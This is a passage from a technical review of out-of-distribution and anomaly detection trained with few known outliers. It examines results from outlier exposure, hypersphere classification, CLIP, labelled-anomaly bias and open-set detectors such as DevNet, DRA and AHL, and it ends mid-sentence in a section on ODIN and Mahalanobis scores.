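Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure worked almost as well with 50,000 varied images as with many more. One later paper used only ten images, and another used one. These two results may not apply to a developer who holds only a few known outliers. The ten images showed the same classes that the detector then had to find. The single image did not, but the researchers had picked it from thousands of candidates by its score on the test.

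### Ten images of the test outliers

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) introduced the term "few-shot outlier exposure". Its main test uses CIFAR-100 as the source and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, which is hard because the two sets contain similar things, such as different kinds of vehicles and mammals. The researchers themselves reached an AUROC of about 96% when they tried to pick out the CIFAR-10 images.

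Their method starts with a vision transformer, a type of neural network, already trained on the roughly 21,000 categories of ImageNet-21k.

1. Fine-tune the network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then freeze it. It now turns each image into an embedding, a vector that summarises the image.
2. Collect a few labelled images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.
3. Train a linear classifier to sort the embeddings into 110 classes, of which 100 are source classes and ten are outlier classes.
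4. For each test image, add up the probabilities of the 100 source classes. A low sum marks the image as an outlier.

Ten outliers would have little influence among 50,000 source images, so the program repeats each of them in training. With N_source source images in K classes and N_out outliers in O classes, the number of repeats is

(N_source / N_out)·(O / K).

With one image per outlier class, each outlier image gets a weight of (50,000/10)·(10/100), or 500, so a single picture of a car counts as much as all 500 pictures in a source class.

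The table gives AUROCs with and without the fine-tuning in step 1. The AUROC for no outliers is calculated from a different score, the distance from an image's embedding to the nearest class centre.

| CIFAR-10 images per class | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 96.2% |
| 1 | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

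Ten images in total bring the AUROC from 96.2% to 98.7%, which removes about two thirds of the remaining error. This is evidence of sample efficiency, but it doesn't test transfer, because every outlier in the test belongs to a class that the classifier has an example of. After fine-tuning, the embeddings of each class lie close together, so one image of a car is enough to show where other cars will be, but it gives no information about guitars. The classifier has to put a guitar into one of its 110 classes, and nothing in its training makes it more likely to choose an outlier class.

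Fort and colleagues ran a similar test on bacterial DNA. The source data were ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test outliers were 60 classes discovered after 2016. Ten examples of each test class raised the AUROC from 77% to 86%. The benchmark also includes 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. Taking the known outliers from those classes, rather than from the test classes, would have tested transfer directly, in a situation much like that of a laboratory that knows current bacteria and will encounter new ones.

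They don't claim more than this. They suggest, for example, adding each outlier to the training data once somebody has found it, so that the model detects similar ones in future. This is sensible for a developer who expects the known shift to come back.

### Random photographs in place of all anomalies

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, tested whether a few outliers help a detector find outliers of other kinds. They worked on anomaly detection, in which the model has only a set of normal examples, not divided into classes, and anything unlike them is an anomaly.

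The main test takes 30 ImageNet classes and treats one, such as airliners, as normal and the other 29 as anomalies at test time. The researchers repeated this with each class as the normal one and averaged the AUROCs. For training, they drew random outliers from ImageNet-22K after removing the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which contains all 30 test classes. No test anomaly therefore belonged to a class used in training, although all the images came from the same collection.

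With about 256 random outliers, an ordinary classifier trained from scratch beat the previous best AUROC of 91.6%, which came from a method that uses no outliers. With the full outlier set, the classifier reached 97.7%. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021), a preliminary version of the study, reported that 64 outliers were enough, but compared against a lower previous best of 85.7%.

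A set of 256 images can replace a very large one, but these images were drawn at random from about 21,000 categories, so few of them show the same kind of thing. A developer with 256 images from one foreseen shift has far less variety.

One of the paper's additional experiments comes closer to that developer's position. Liznerski and colleagues took CIFAR-10 classes as normal and drew all the outliers from a single CIFAR-100 class. A network trained only to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that are not cars, although the test contained no beavers. What it learned from one kind of outlier therefore transferred to others. Results improved with more outlier classes, but one class already worked well, and the researchers conclude that variety matters less than one might expect. The results are averages over randomly chosen classes, so they don't rule out that some classes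 did harm. As in Hendrycks and colleagues' similar experiment, each added class brought more images as well as more variety.

### A half-space and a ball

Liznerski and colleagues compared two training objectives that produce very different boundaries around the normal data. Both use a network φ to turn an image x into a vector, then compute p(x), the estimated probability that x is normal. They also share the cross-entropy loss used for the probes on language models, which is −log p(x) for a normal image and −log(1 − p(x)) for an outlier. They differ only in how they compute p(x).

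An ordinary binary classifier uses

p(x) = σ(w·φ(x) + b),

with σ as in a linear probe. It accepts every vector on one side of a flat boundary. This region is a half-space, and it has no outer limit.

Hypersphere classification uses

p(x) = exp(−‖φ(x)‖²),

which is 1 at the origin and falls in every direction, so the accepted region is a ball. The loss for a normal image is then simply its squared distance from the origin. For an outlier it is −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)), or 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1 but only 0.02 at a squared distance of 4. Training therefore pulls normal images towards the centre and pushes outliers away, with hardly any push on those already far out.

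The ball goes back to Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, trained without outliers. Deep SVDD minimises the average squared distance of the normal data from a fixed centre c,

(1/n)·Σ ‖φ(x_i) − c‖²,

and uses the distance from c as the anomaly score. Deep SAD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, introduced a year later, adds a term for each labelled anomaly. The term is the inverse of the squared distance,

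1 / ‖φ(x) − c‖²,

so an anomaly at a squared distance of 0.25 costs 4, and one at a squared distance of 4 costs 0.25. Subtracting the squared distance would have been simpler, but a network can lower that loss without limit by pushing anomalies ever further out, and in their experiments training diverged.

Ruff and colleagues chose this design because classification relies on the assumption that members of a class resemble one another. That assumption is reasonable for normal data, but anomalies can differ from normal data in unrelated ways.

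A two-dimensional example shows why this matters for a single known shift. Suppose normal images lie around (0, 0) and all the training outliers lie close to (4, 0). With w = (−2, 0) and b = 4, the classifier's boundary is halfway between them. The table compares the classifier's score with the distance from the centre of a ball around the normal data.

| Point | What lies there | Classifier's probability of "normal" | Squared distance from the centre |
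|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | normal images | 98.2% | 0 |
| (4, 0) | the known outliers | 1.8% | 16 |
| (0, 5) | a new kind of outlier | 98.2% | 25 |
| (−6, 0) | another new kind | over 99.99% | 36 |

The classifier has learned only that outliers lie to the right. It is most confident that an image is normal at (−6, 0), the point furthest from the normal data. A detector based on distance rejects both new kinds of outlier. Liznerski and colleagues trained small networks on two-dimensional data and found this difference when the outliers were clustered, but both objectives worked when outliers surrounded the normal data.

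The ball protects less in a deep network than it does in the example. The network also learns the features, and it may map a new kind of outlier into the ball, since neither loss constrains where it maps inputs that are absent from training.

### Results with few photographs

On photographs, hypersphere classification did better than the ordinary classifier only with very few outliers. The ordinary classifier overtook it at eight outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on the ImageNet test and on CUB, a set of 200 bird species. With the full outlier sets, the two methods were within a point of each other on all three datasets.

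Ruff and colleagues suggest that a photograph is unusually informative because its features at several scales, from overall colour to fine texture, are each an example of something that is not normal. To test this, they blurred the 64 training outliers in the ImageNet test. Detection dropped sharply after even a little blurring.

I doubt this is conclusive, because they blurred only the outliers. A network could then separate the training images by sharpness alone and accept any sharp anomaly as normal at test time, much as Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier memorized added noise. The 2022 paper's single-outlier experiments avoid this problem by removing fine detail from every training and test image. The best AUROC for hypersphere classification on ImageNet fell only from 79.3% to 77.2%, which suggests that fine detail matters less than the blurring experiment implied, at least with one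 outlier.

The 79.3% is also the paper's headline result for a single well-chosen image. Liznerski and colleagues found the image with an evolutionary search that began with 64 random candidates and ran for 50 rounds. To score a candidate, they trained a network with that image as its only outlier and measured the AUROC on the test set. The search scored about 3,300 candidates for each normal class, some of them repeats. They searched for the worst image in the same way. The next table gives the average AUROCs. The figures for no outliers come from Deep SVDD runs with different training settings, so the comparison with them is rough.

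| Normal classes | Outlier used in training | Hypersphere | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes | none | 59.7% | – |
| Ten ImageNet classes | best single image | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | worst single image | 39.2% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 64.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | best single image | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | worst single image | 43.3% | 31.6% |

For hypersphere classification on ImageNet, one image could raise the AUROC by about 20 points or lower it by as much. With the worst images, both objectives did worse than chance. The worst images often had colours similar to those of the normal class.

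The 79.3% result depends on choosing the outlier by its score on the test anomalies, which is tuning on the unseen shift. It shows how much one image can contribute if somebody already knows which one to use, but it is not evidence of transfer. With hypersphere classification, about 32 random images gave roughly the same result, and a developer can collect those without test data.

### Where few outliers fail

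The next table gives AUROCs on other tests. The third and fourth columns give results with the full outlier sets, and the last two are for CLIP, a pretrained model described below. The row for 29 ImageNet classes reverses the main test, with 29 classes normal and the remaining one anomalous.

| Normal data | No outliers (Deep SVDD) | Hypersphere | Ordinary classifier | CLIP, no further training | CLIP, trained with outliers |
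|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class | 61.1% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 29 ImageNet classes | 49.7% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| One species of bird | 59.0% | 83.2% | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| One kind of texture | 56.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| One type of manufactured item | 64.0% | 70.1% | 66.1% | 56.4% | 76.2% |
| One handwritten digit (MNIST) | 95.8% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

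(For MNIST without outliers, the paper's summary gives 97.6%, but its figures for the ten digits average 95.8%.)

When the normal data covered 29 classes instead of one, both objectives needed more outliers to do well, and even with the full set of outliers they scored about nine points below their one-class results. This is the most relevant failure for a deployed model, because its source data usually covers many kinds of input. The main test is unusually easy in this respect because its normal data contains only one class.

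Labelled outliers may also help more when the normal data is varied. *Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2021) tested Deep SAD on photographs of clothing, with labelled anomalies from two classes making up 1% of the training set. With one normal class, AUROC rose from 87.7% to 88.1%, far less than the spread of about five points between runs. With three normal classes, it rose from 78.3% to 83.5%.

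When the anomalies were subtle, as in textures and manufactured items, the number of random photographs hardly affected the results. Photographs of cats and trucks are little help in detecting a defect such as a scratch on a screw. On the manufactured items, the best existing method used features from a pretrained network and reached about 99% without random photographs.

On MNIST, whose images are small and simple, the ordinary classifier needed many outliers, while hypersphere classification did well with one, as the two-dimensional example suggests. But there was little room for outliers to improve results, because Deep SVDD already did well without them.

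### The contribution of pretrained features

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million images and their captions to give matching images and texts similar vectors. To use it as an anomaly detector, Liznerski and colleagues compared each test image with two texts, for example "a photo of a airliner" and "a photo of something". With s_class and s_any for the two similarities, the anomaly score is

exp(100·s_any) / (exp(100·s_class) + exp(100·s_any)).

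This method needs no outliers or normal images, only the name of the normal class. Its AUROC on the main ImageNet test was 99.88%, and training CLIP on normal images and outliers added only 0.02 points. So for photographs of everyday things, a developer who can use CLIP has little need for outliers.

CLIP alone was close to chance on handwritten digits (MNIST) and manufactured items. Its AUROC was 24.7% when sixes were the normal class. Training with outliers raised the MNIST average from 59.0% to 96.0%, although some of that gain may come from the normal images used in the same training.

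Pretraining also accounts for most of the improvement in the test of CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The pretrained and fine-tuned transformer raised the best AUROC from 85% to 96.2% without outliers, and one image per outlier class added another 2.5 points. Without fine-tuning on the source, the transformer reached only 95.7%, even with ten images per outlier class.

The labels used in pretraining also seem to matter. Fort and colleagues compared two transformers that had nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-100 and were given no known outliers. The one pretrained with ImageNet-21k's labels had an AUROC of 93.1%, and the one pretrained on the same images without labels had 88.8%.

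This makes it less clear what counts as an unseen shift. ImageNet-21k and CLIP's training images almost certainly include cars and birds, so pretraining on either exposes a detector to those kinds of outliers even if its developer supplies none. Liznerski and colleagues raise this problem and note that CLIP's developers removed images overlapping with their test tasks and saw only an insignificant drop in average performance. But removing the overlapping images does not remove all other pictures of cars and birds. Results on everyday photographs are therefore weak evidence about shifts that pretraining did not cover.

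With models like CLIP, a developer can also describe outliers in words. When Fort and colleagues gave CLIP only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, it detected CIFAR-10 images as outliers with an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes raised this to 94.7%. Like the outlier images they used, these names came from the same classes as the test outliers.

Later methods use general descriptions of what an image is not, or auxiliary and synthetic outliers. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) argues that these methods often depend heavily on the availability and quality of such descriptions and outliers, and proposes a detector that uses only source data. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, reports a similar dependence in older image-only detectors. Those trained with outliers generally perform better, but their performance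 depends on which outliers are used.

In work on vision-language models, "few-shot" often describes methods that learn from examples other than outliers. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it for methods that learn from a few images of the source classes. A developer comparing such results should check what the few images show before taking a high AUROC as evidence that a few known outliers will be enough.

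## Labelled anomalies of one kind and the bias they bring

Tests of detectors trained with a few labelled outliers usually report an average over many kinds of anomaly. If training on one kind, such as beavers, improves the average, the detector may have become much better at finding some kinds and worse at finding others. A developer whose known examples are all of one kind, such as news questions or photographs of a single type of defect, needs to know which kinds the detector has become worse at finding.

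In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) trained anomaly detectors with and without labelled anomalies of one kind. They then tested the detectors on each of the other kinds, measuring gains and losses separately.

### Relative scoring bias

An anomaly detector raises an alarm when an input's anomaly score passes a threshold. To compare two detectors fairly, Ye and colleagues set each one's threshold so that both raise false alarms on the same share of normal inputs. The relative scoring bias is the difference between their detection rates,

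ξ = TPR_with − TPR_without,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of anomalies that the detector catches, with or without labelled anomalies in its training. Each kind of anomaly has its own ξ. A negative value means that the labelled anomalies made that kind harder to detect.

When scores follow bell curves, the detection rate has a simple formula. Suppose normal scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the scores of one kind of anomaly have mean μ_a and standard deviation σ_a. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is μ₀ + 1.645·σ₀, and the detection rate is

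Φ((μ_a − μ₀ − 1.645·σ₀) / σ_a),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

In an invented example, normal scores have a mean of 0 and every standard deviation is 1, so the threshold is 1.645. Two kinds of anomaly each start with a mean score of 2. Training on labelled examples of one kind raises that kind's mean to 3.5 but lowers the unseen kind's mean to 1.

| Kind of anomaly | Mean score | Detection rate | AUROC |
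|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, before | 2 | 64% | 92% |
| Known kind, after | 3.5 | 97% | 99% |
| Unseen kind, after | 1 | 26% | 76% |

The relative scoring bias is +33 points for the known kind and −38 for the unseen one. A developer who tests only on fresh examples of the known kind would see only the gain. If both kinds are equally common, the overall detection rate falls only from 64% to 61%. The AUROC of 76% for the unseen kind also looks tolerable, although the detector now misses three quarters of these anomalies.

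Detection can get worse even when the scores of the unseen kind of anomaly stay the same. If training spreads the normal scores to a standard deviation of 1.5, the threshold must rise to 2.47 to keep false alarms at 5%. The detector then catches only 32% of anomalies whose scores average 2.

Ye and colleagues also derived how many test examples are needed to estimate ξ. Halving the error takes about four times as many examples, and rare anomalies require larger samples. The result does not help with a truly unseen kind of anomaly, because the developer has no examples to test on.

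### Shirts, sneakers and radio signals

The experiments used three datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of ten types of clothing and accessories. StatLog contains satellite images of soils and crops. The third dataset records radio signals on a mobile network, either in normal use or during one of four kinds of attack.

Two of the six detectors, Deep SVDD and an autoencoder, learn only from normal data. The autoencoder compresses an input, rebuilds it and uses the reconstruction error as its anomaly score. The other four detectors also learn from labelled anomalies. Deep SAD and hypersphere classification extend Deep SVDD, while a supervised autoencoder and an "autoencoding binary classifier" extend the autoencoder. Ye and colleagues set every threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

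The next table gives detection rates with tops as the normal class. For the last three columns, Ye and colleagues trained Deep SAD on 6,000 tops and far fewer labelled anomalies (600 when they all came from one class). Brackets mark the classes the labelled anomalies came from.

| Test class | No labelled anomalies (Deep SVDD) | Shirts | Sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
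| Shirt | 9% | (71%) | 11% | (69%) |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | (100%) | (100%) |

Shirts look like tops, and training on labelled shirts made the detector much better at finding pullovers and coats, which look like shirts, but much worse at finding boots, sneakers and trousers. The average detection rate over the eight classes other than shirts went from 38% to 40%, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that the labelled shirts made almost no difference.

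The same pattern appears in the radio signals, where a missed anomaly is a missed attack. Deep SVDD caught 99% of both wideband attacks but only 2 or 3% of the narrowband ones. After training on one narrowband attack, Deep SAD caught 93% of the other narrowband attack but only 38% and 50% of the two wideband attacks.

The ball-shaped boundary of Deep SAD and hypersphere classification did not prevent these losses, since the network can learn to map boots into the ball. The autoencoders also had losses. With shirts as the labelled anomalies, the supervised autoencoder still detected 90% of boots but only 7% of trousers, whereas the ordinary autoencoder detected 59% of trousers.

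Training on labelled sneakers, which do not look like tops, did little harm. It improved detection of sandals, boots and bags and left detection of most other classes unchanged. Ye and colleagues conclude that labelled anomalies resembling normal data improve detection of similar anomalies but can sharply reduce detection of others. They also conclude that labelled anomalies unlike normal data are more useful than having none. They suggest that separating shirts from tops requires larger changes to the scoring function than separating sneakers from tops.

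Part of this contrast may arise simply because some detection rates were already too low to fall much. The classes least like sneakers are mostly those that resemble tops, and Deep SVDD had a detection rate of only 13% on them. Similarly, detection rates for the unseen narrowband attacks started at 2 and 3%, so training on a wideband attack could hardly lower them. The detection rate for trousers started higher and fell from 32% with Deep SVDD to 11% with hypersphere classification trained on sneakers.

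The satellite images are better evidence for the conclusion, because Deep SVDD detected several of their classes fairly well. With very damp grey soil as the normal class, training on red soil as the labelled anomaly raised detection of all four other classes. Red soil looks different from the normal class. Training instead on damp grey soil, which looks similar to it, reduced detection of soil with vegetation from 40% to 19%. But each dataset supplied only one similar and one different labelled class, so the conclusion is based on six choices of known anomaly and some mixtures.

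A developer can't avoid the problem just by choosing labelled anomalies that look unlike normal data. Anomalies that look similar to normal data are often the ones the original detector misses, and training on sneakers barely improves detection of shirts. Using both kinds removed most of the damage, but the detection rate for trousers, which are unlike either, was still 5%. Detection of trousers got worse in all three proportions of shirts to sneakers that Ye and colleagues tried.

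Another option is to run the original detector beside the new one and raise an alarm if either does. In the invented example, giving each a false alarm rate of 2.5% keeps the total at or below 5%. The new detector then catches 94% of the known kind, and the original still catches 52% of the unseen kind, twice as many as the new detector alone would catch. This requires running a second detector on every input, but it limits the drop in detection for kinds that nobody has thought to test.

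### A classifier trained on blue digits

*Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of a detector learning the wrong feature. The experiment used handwritten digits in seven colours and treated a digit as normal if it was red or a one. A green seven, which is neither, was therefore an anomaly.

An ordinary binary classifier trained to separate the normal digits from blue anomalies alone had an AUROC of 75% when tested on anomalies in general. The same type of classifier reached 98% when trained by outlier exposure on coloured handwritten letters. If blue digits made up a sixth of the test anomalies and the first classifier detected all of them, its AUROC on the other colours was about 70%.

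To see what the classifier had learned, Liznerski and colleagues trained a second network to alter each anomaly as little as possible until the classifier labelled it normal. With the classifier trained on letters, the network correctly turned anomalies red or changed them into ones. With the classifier trained on blue anomalies, the altered images looked roughly normal only when the original was blue, and a cyan five or a yellow eight did not become a normal digit. They conclude that this classifier had learned to treat blue as anomalous and could not generalise to other colours.

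The detector cannot have relied on blueness alone, since blue ones were normal. But a rule such as "blue and not a one" would fit the training data perfectly and still miss every anomaly in another colour. The developer would not notice this failure by testing on new blue digits.

The experiment compares the blue anomalies with a varied outlier set rather than with no outliers, so it doesn't directly show that the blue anomalies made detection worse. Deep SVDD, which used no outliers, averaged 76.9% over seven ways of dividing the coloured digits into normal and anomalous, close to the 75% here. The blue anomalies therefore probably added little, if anything, to detection overall.

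### Methods designed for unseen anomalies

Some researchers have tried to keep the benefit of labelled anomalies without the bias. In open-set supervised anomaly detection, they train a model on normal data and a few labelled anomalies, and aim to also detect kinds of anomaly absent from training.

**Deviation networks.** An early method, called DevNet, comes from Pang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks*. A network gives each image a single anomaly score φ(x). The program draws reference scores from a fixed bell curve, computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and measures how far the image deviates from them:

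(φ(x) − μ) / σ.

Training pushes this deviation towards zero for normal images and makes it large and positive for labelled anomalies. DevNet scores small patches of the image separately and uses the most anomalous ones, so that a small defect such as a scratch can still raise the score of an otherwise normal image. Pang and colleagues expect anything that departs from what the network has learned as normal to get a high score. However, the loss directly raises only the scores of the known anomalies and sets no target for defects that were not in the training data.

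**DRA.** Three of the four researchers behind DevNet later reported that it tends to overfit the known anomalies. Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, proposed DRA, which has four small scoring networks on top of a shared image network:

- The first learns from the labelled anomalies, much as DevNet does.
- The second learns from artificial anomalies. For most datasets, the program copies a rectangle from a normal image, changes its colours and pastes it elsewhere in the image. For medical images it uses pictures from another medical dataset instead.
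- The third subtracts the average features of five normal reference images from those of the test image and judges the difference. It trains on both the labelled and the artificial anomalies.
- The fourth learns what whole normal images look like.

The anomaly score is the sum of the first three outputs minus the fourth. A defect unlike the labelled ones can therefore still get a high score if it looks like an artificial anomaly or differs from the reference images in a recognizable way.

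Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023) introduced AHL in *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*. The method builds on an existing detector, such as DRA, and adds training to prepare it for unseen anomalies.

1. It sorts the normal images into three clusters and builds seven small training problems from them. Each has a training half and a test half, which contain different clusters of normal images and different labelled anomalies.
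2. It adds artificial anomalies to both halves, using a different technique for each half.
3. It trains one model on the training half of each problem and measures its errors on the test half.
4. It uses these errors to update a single combined model, whose weights become the starting point for the seven models in the next round.

Models that seem to generalise well count for more in the update. If r_i is the estimated error of model i, its weight is

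exp(−r_i) / Σ_j exp(−r_j).

The rehearsal rewards a model for detecting anomalies it did not train on, but those anomalies are either artificial or of the known kind. If all the labelled anomalies are cuts in a carpet, no test half will contain a real stain. If there is only one labelled anomaly, AHL has to put it in both halves.

### The hard setting

The standard test for these methods is the "hard setting" of Ding and colleagues, in which every labelled training anomaly comes from one class and the test set excludes that class. This holds out kinds of anomaly, as required, but the normal images and camera stay the same.

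The next table gives AUROCs, averaged over all choices of known class. In the last three columns, the first figure is for one labelled anomaly and the second for ten. KDAD is a detector that learns only from normal images.

| Dataset | KDAD, no anomalies | DevNet | DRA | AHL with DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 77.9% | 76.7% → 84.7% | 90.1% → 93.5% | 93.2% → 94.9% |
| Metal nuts | 73.4% | 85.5% → 96.5% | 93.2% → 94.5% | 93.9% → 97.1% |
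| AITEX (fabric) | 58.0% | 64.6% → 68.3% | 68.4% → 73.3% | 70.7% → 74.7% |
| ELPV (solar cells) | 73.7% | 64.8% → 70.2% | 70.3% → 76.6% | 74.0% → 78.8% |
| Mastcam (images from Mars) | 64.4% | 51.1% → 58.8% | 66.7% → 69.5% | 67.3% → 72.1% |
| Hyper-Kvasir (endoscopy) | 40.3% | 59.5% → 82.2% | 70.0% → 84.4% | 70.6% → 85.4% |

With one labelled anomaly, DevNet did worse than KDAD on three of the six datasets and scored close to chance on the Mars images. DRA beat KDAD on every dataset, except on solar cells when it had only one example. Even with ten, DRA scored 73.1% on solar cells to KDAD's 79.6% when the known class was defects from monocrystalline cells and the test defects came from polycrystalline ones.

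DRA differs from KDAD in its artificial anomalies and its network as well as its labelled anomalies, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the labels. With nothing else changed, increasing the labelled anomalies from one to ten, all of a single class, raised DRA's AUROC on other classes by 5.5 points on average, with a gain on all six datasets. So labelled anomalies of one kind can help detect unseen kinds. AHL's rehearsal added between 0.3 and 3.2 points to DRA when Zhu and colleagues reran both.

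How much carries over depends on the dataset. Ding and colleagues also tested DRA with ten labelled anomalies drawn at random from all classes. It then scored 84.8% on the Mars images, up from 69.5% in the hard setting, and 89.3% on fabric, up from 73.3%. On the endoscopy images, the two settings gave almost the same score (83.4% and 84.4%). The four endoscopy classes are two forms of Barrett's oesophagus and two grades of oesophagitis, so an unseen class is never very different from the known one. Fabric has 12 classes of defect, and the Mars images have 11 kinds of novelty, ranging from drill holes to meteorites.

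### A stronger detector without anomalies

KDAD is also a weak baseline, and it does worse than chance on the endoscopy images. Zhu and colleagues report results for PatchCore, which stores features of small patches from normal images and scores a test image by how far its patches are from the nearest stored ones. They tested PatchCore on all classes of anomaly, not in the hard setting. But KDAD's results are almost the same in both settings, which suggests that the settings are about equally difficult for a detector trained only on normal data.

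| Dataset | KDAD, hard setting | KDAD, all classes | PatchCore, all classes | AHL with ten anomalies, hard setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITEX | 58.0% | 57.6% | 78.3% | 74.7% |
| ELPV | 73.7% | 74.4% | 91.6% | 78.8% |
| Mastcam | 64.4% | 64.2% | 80.9% | 72.1% |
| Hyper-Kvasir | 40.3% | 40.1% | 49.4% | 85.4% |

If PatchCore's results also carry over to the hard setting, it would beat AHL on three of these four datasets without any labelled anomalies. Carpets and metal nuts belong to MVTec AD, a collection of 15 kinds of object and material on which PatchCore averages 99.2%, so it would probably beat AHL on them too. Zhu and colleagues write that AHL substantially outperforms PatchCore, but in their comparison PatchCore is ahead on MVTec AD and on solar cells, even though AHL is given ten anomalies from all classes.

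A developer should therefore try a strong detector trained on normal data before using labelled anomalies of one kind. The endoscopy result shows that labelled anomalies may still be worth using when detectors trained on normal data fail and the unseen anomalies are likely to closely resemble the known ones.

The same caution applies to an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues also changed the material. They trained AHL with defects in one material, such as leather, then adjusted it using only normal images of another, such as carpet. Its AUROC averaged 98.9% over the 20 pairs of materials, against 95.2% for DRA. These high scores may not reflect excellent transfer, because these materials are also part of MVTec AD, where PatchCore's average shows that defects are generally easy to find without labelled examples.

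### Defects in three dimensions

In *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the problem to 3D scans of machine parts. Their dataset, Open-Industry, contains 2,400 scans of washers, screws and similar parts from production lines. Each scan has about 90,000 points, and in faulty parts an average of 1.2% of the points are defective. The five types of defect are bumps, hollows, scratches, scars and deformations. The labelled examples come from some of these types, and the test uses the others.

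Their detector, Open3D-AD, describes the shape of the surface around selected points and stores two sets of these descriptions, one from normal parts and one from defects. The second set includes artificial defects, which the program makes by distorting normal scans. It also removes the stored defect descriptions closest to normal ones, because most of the surface of a faulty part is normal. If s_N is the adjusted distance from a test point to the nearest normal description and s_A the adjusted distance to the nearest defect description, the point's score is

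s_N·(1 − 0.3·s_A),

and the highest score of any point is the score of the part.

The second factor favours known defects because it lowers the score of a defect that is unlike them. Suppose two defects are equally far from the normal data, with s_N = 2. If one matches a stored defect exactly (s_A = 0), it scores 2, while an unfamiliar one with s_A = 2 scores only 0.8. How much this matters in practice depends on how large the distances usually are.

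The next table gives AUROCs for telling faulty parts from normal ones when the fault is of an unseen type. Each cell gives the result for the smaller number of labelled anomalies, then the result for twice as many. Liang and colleagues adapted DevNet and DRA to 3D data in two ways each, so the table shows the better version of each for each number of labelled anomalies.

| Dataset | Labelled anomalies | DevNet | DRA | Open3D-AD |
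|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Industry | 5 → 10 | 64.5% → 64.7% | 67.1% → 70.8% | 84.4% → 82.7% |
| Real3D-AD | 2 → 4 | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.9% → 48.7% | 72.9% → 72.4% |
| Anomaly-ShapeNet | 2 → 4 | 59.1% → 55.6% | 68.2% → 62.6% | 86.7% → 86.2% |

Open3D-AD performs far better than the two older methods, which are at chance on Real3D-AD. But doubling the number of labelled anomalies did not improve its detection of faulty parts on any of the three datasets. Extra examples did help it locate the defective points on Open-Industry, raising its point-level AUROC from 70.5% to 76.3%. The comparison also lacks a detector trained only on normal parts, so the advantage of Open3D-AD may come from its surface descriptions and artificial defects rather than from the labelled real defects.

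## Detectors fitted to one outlier dataset

Most of the methods in the last section train a network on the known anomalies. Many OOD detectors for image classifiers instead leave the classifier unchanged, compute a score from its outputs or internal features, and use known outliers only to set some constants in that score. Whether such a detector also works on other outliers depends on how many constants there are and, even more, on what the score takes as input.

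### Two constants or one weight per layer

ODIN, the detector that served earlier as the example of tuning, has two constants besides its threshold. If f_i(x) is the classifier's raw score for class i, the probability of that class at temperature T is

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T).

Raising T makes the probabilities more equal, but it also changes which images get the highest confidence. At T = 1, the top probability depends mostly on how far the top raw score is above the runner-up. At T = 1,000, the highest value that Liang and colleagues tried, it depends almost entirely on how far the top raw score is above the average raw score.

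| Raw scores | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 1 | 95.2% | 33.47% |
| 6, 2, 2 | 96.5% | 33.42% |

The second image has the higher confidence at T = 1 and the lower at T = 1,000. ODIN then moves every pixel by the second constant, ε, in the direction that raises the top probability,

x̃ = x + ε·sign(∇ log S_top(x; T)),

and uses the top probability of the altered image as its score.

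ODIN reduced the share of accepted outliers from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, with CIFAR-10 as the source. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's constants on other pictures from the same outlier collection, although they write that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant". *Generalized ODIN* (2020) proposes a way to choose one of these constants, ε, without outliers.

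The Mahalanobis detector has more to fit. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's features are from those of the nearest source class. For layer ℓ of the network, the score is

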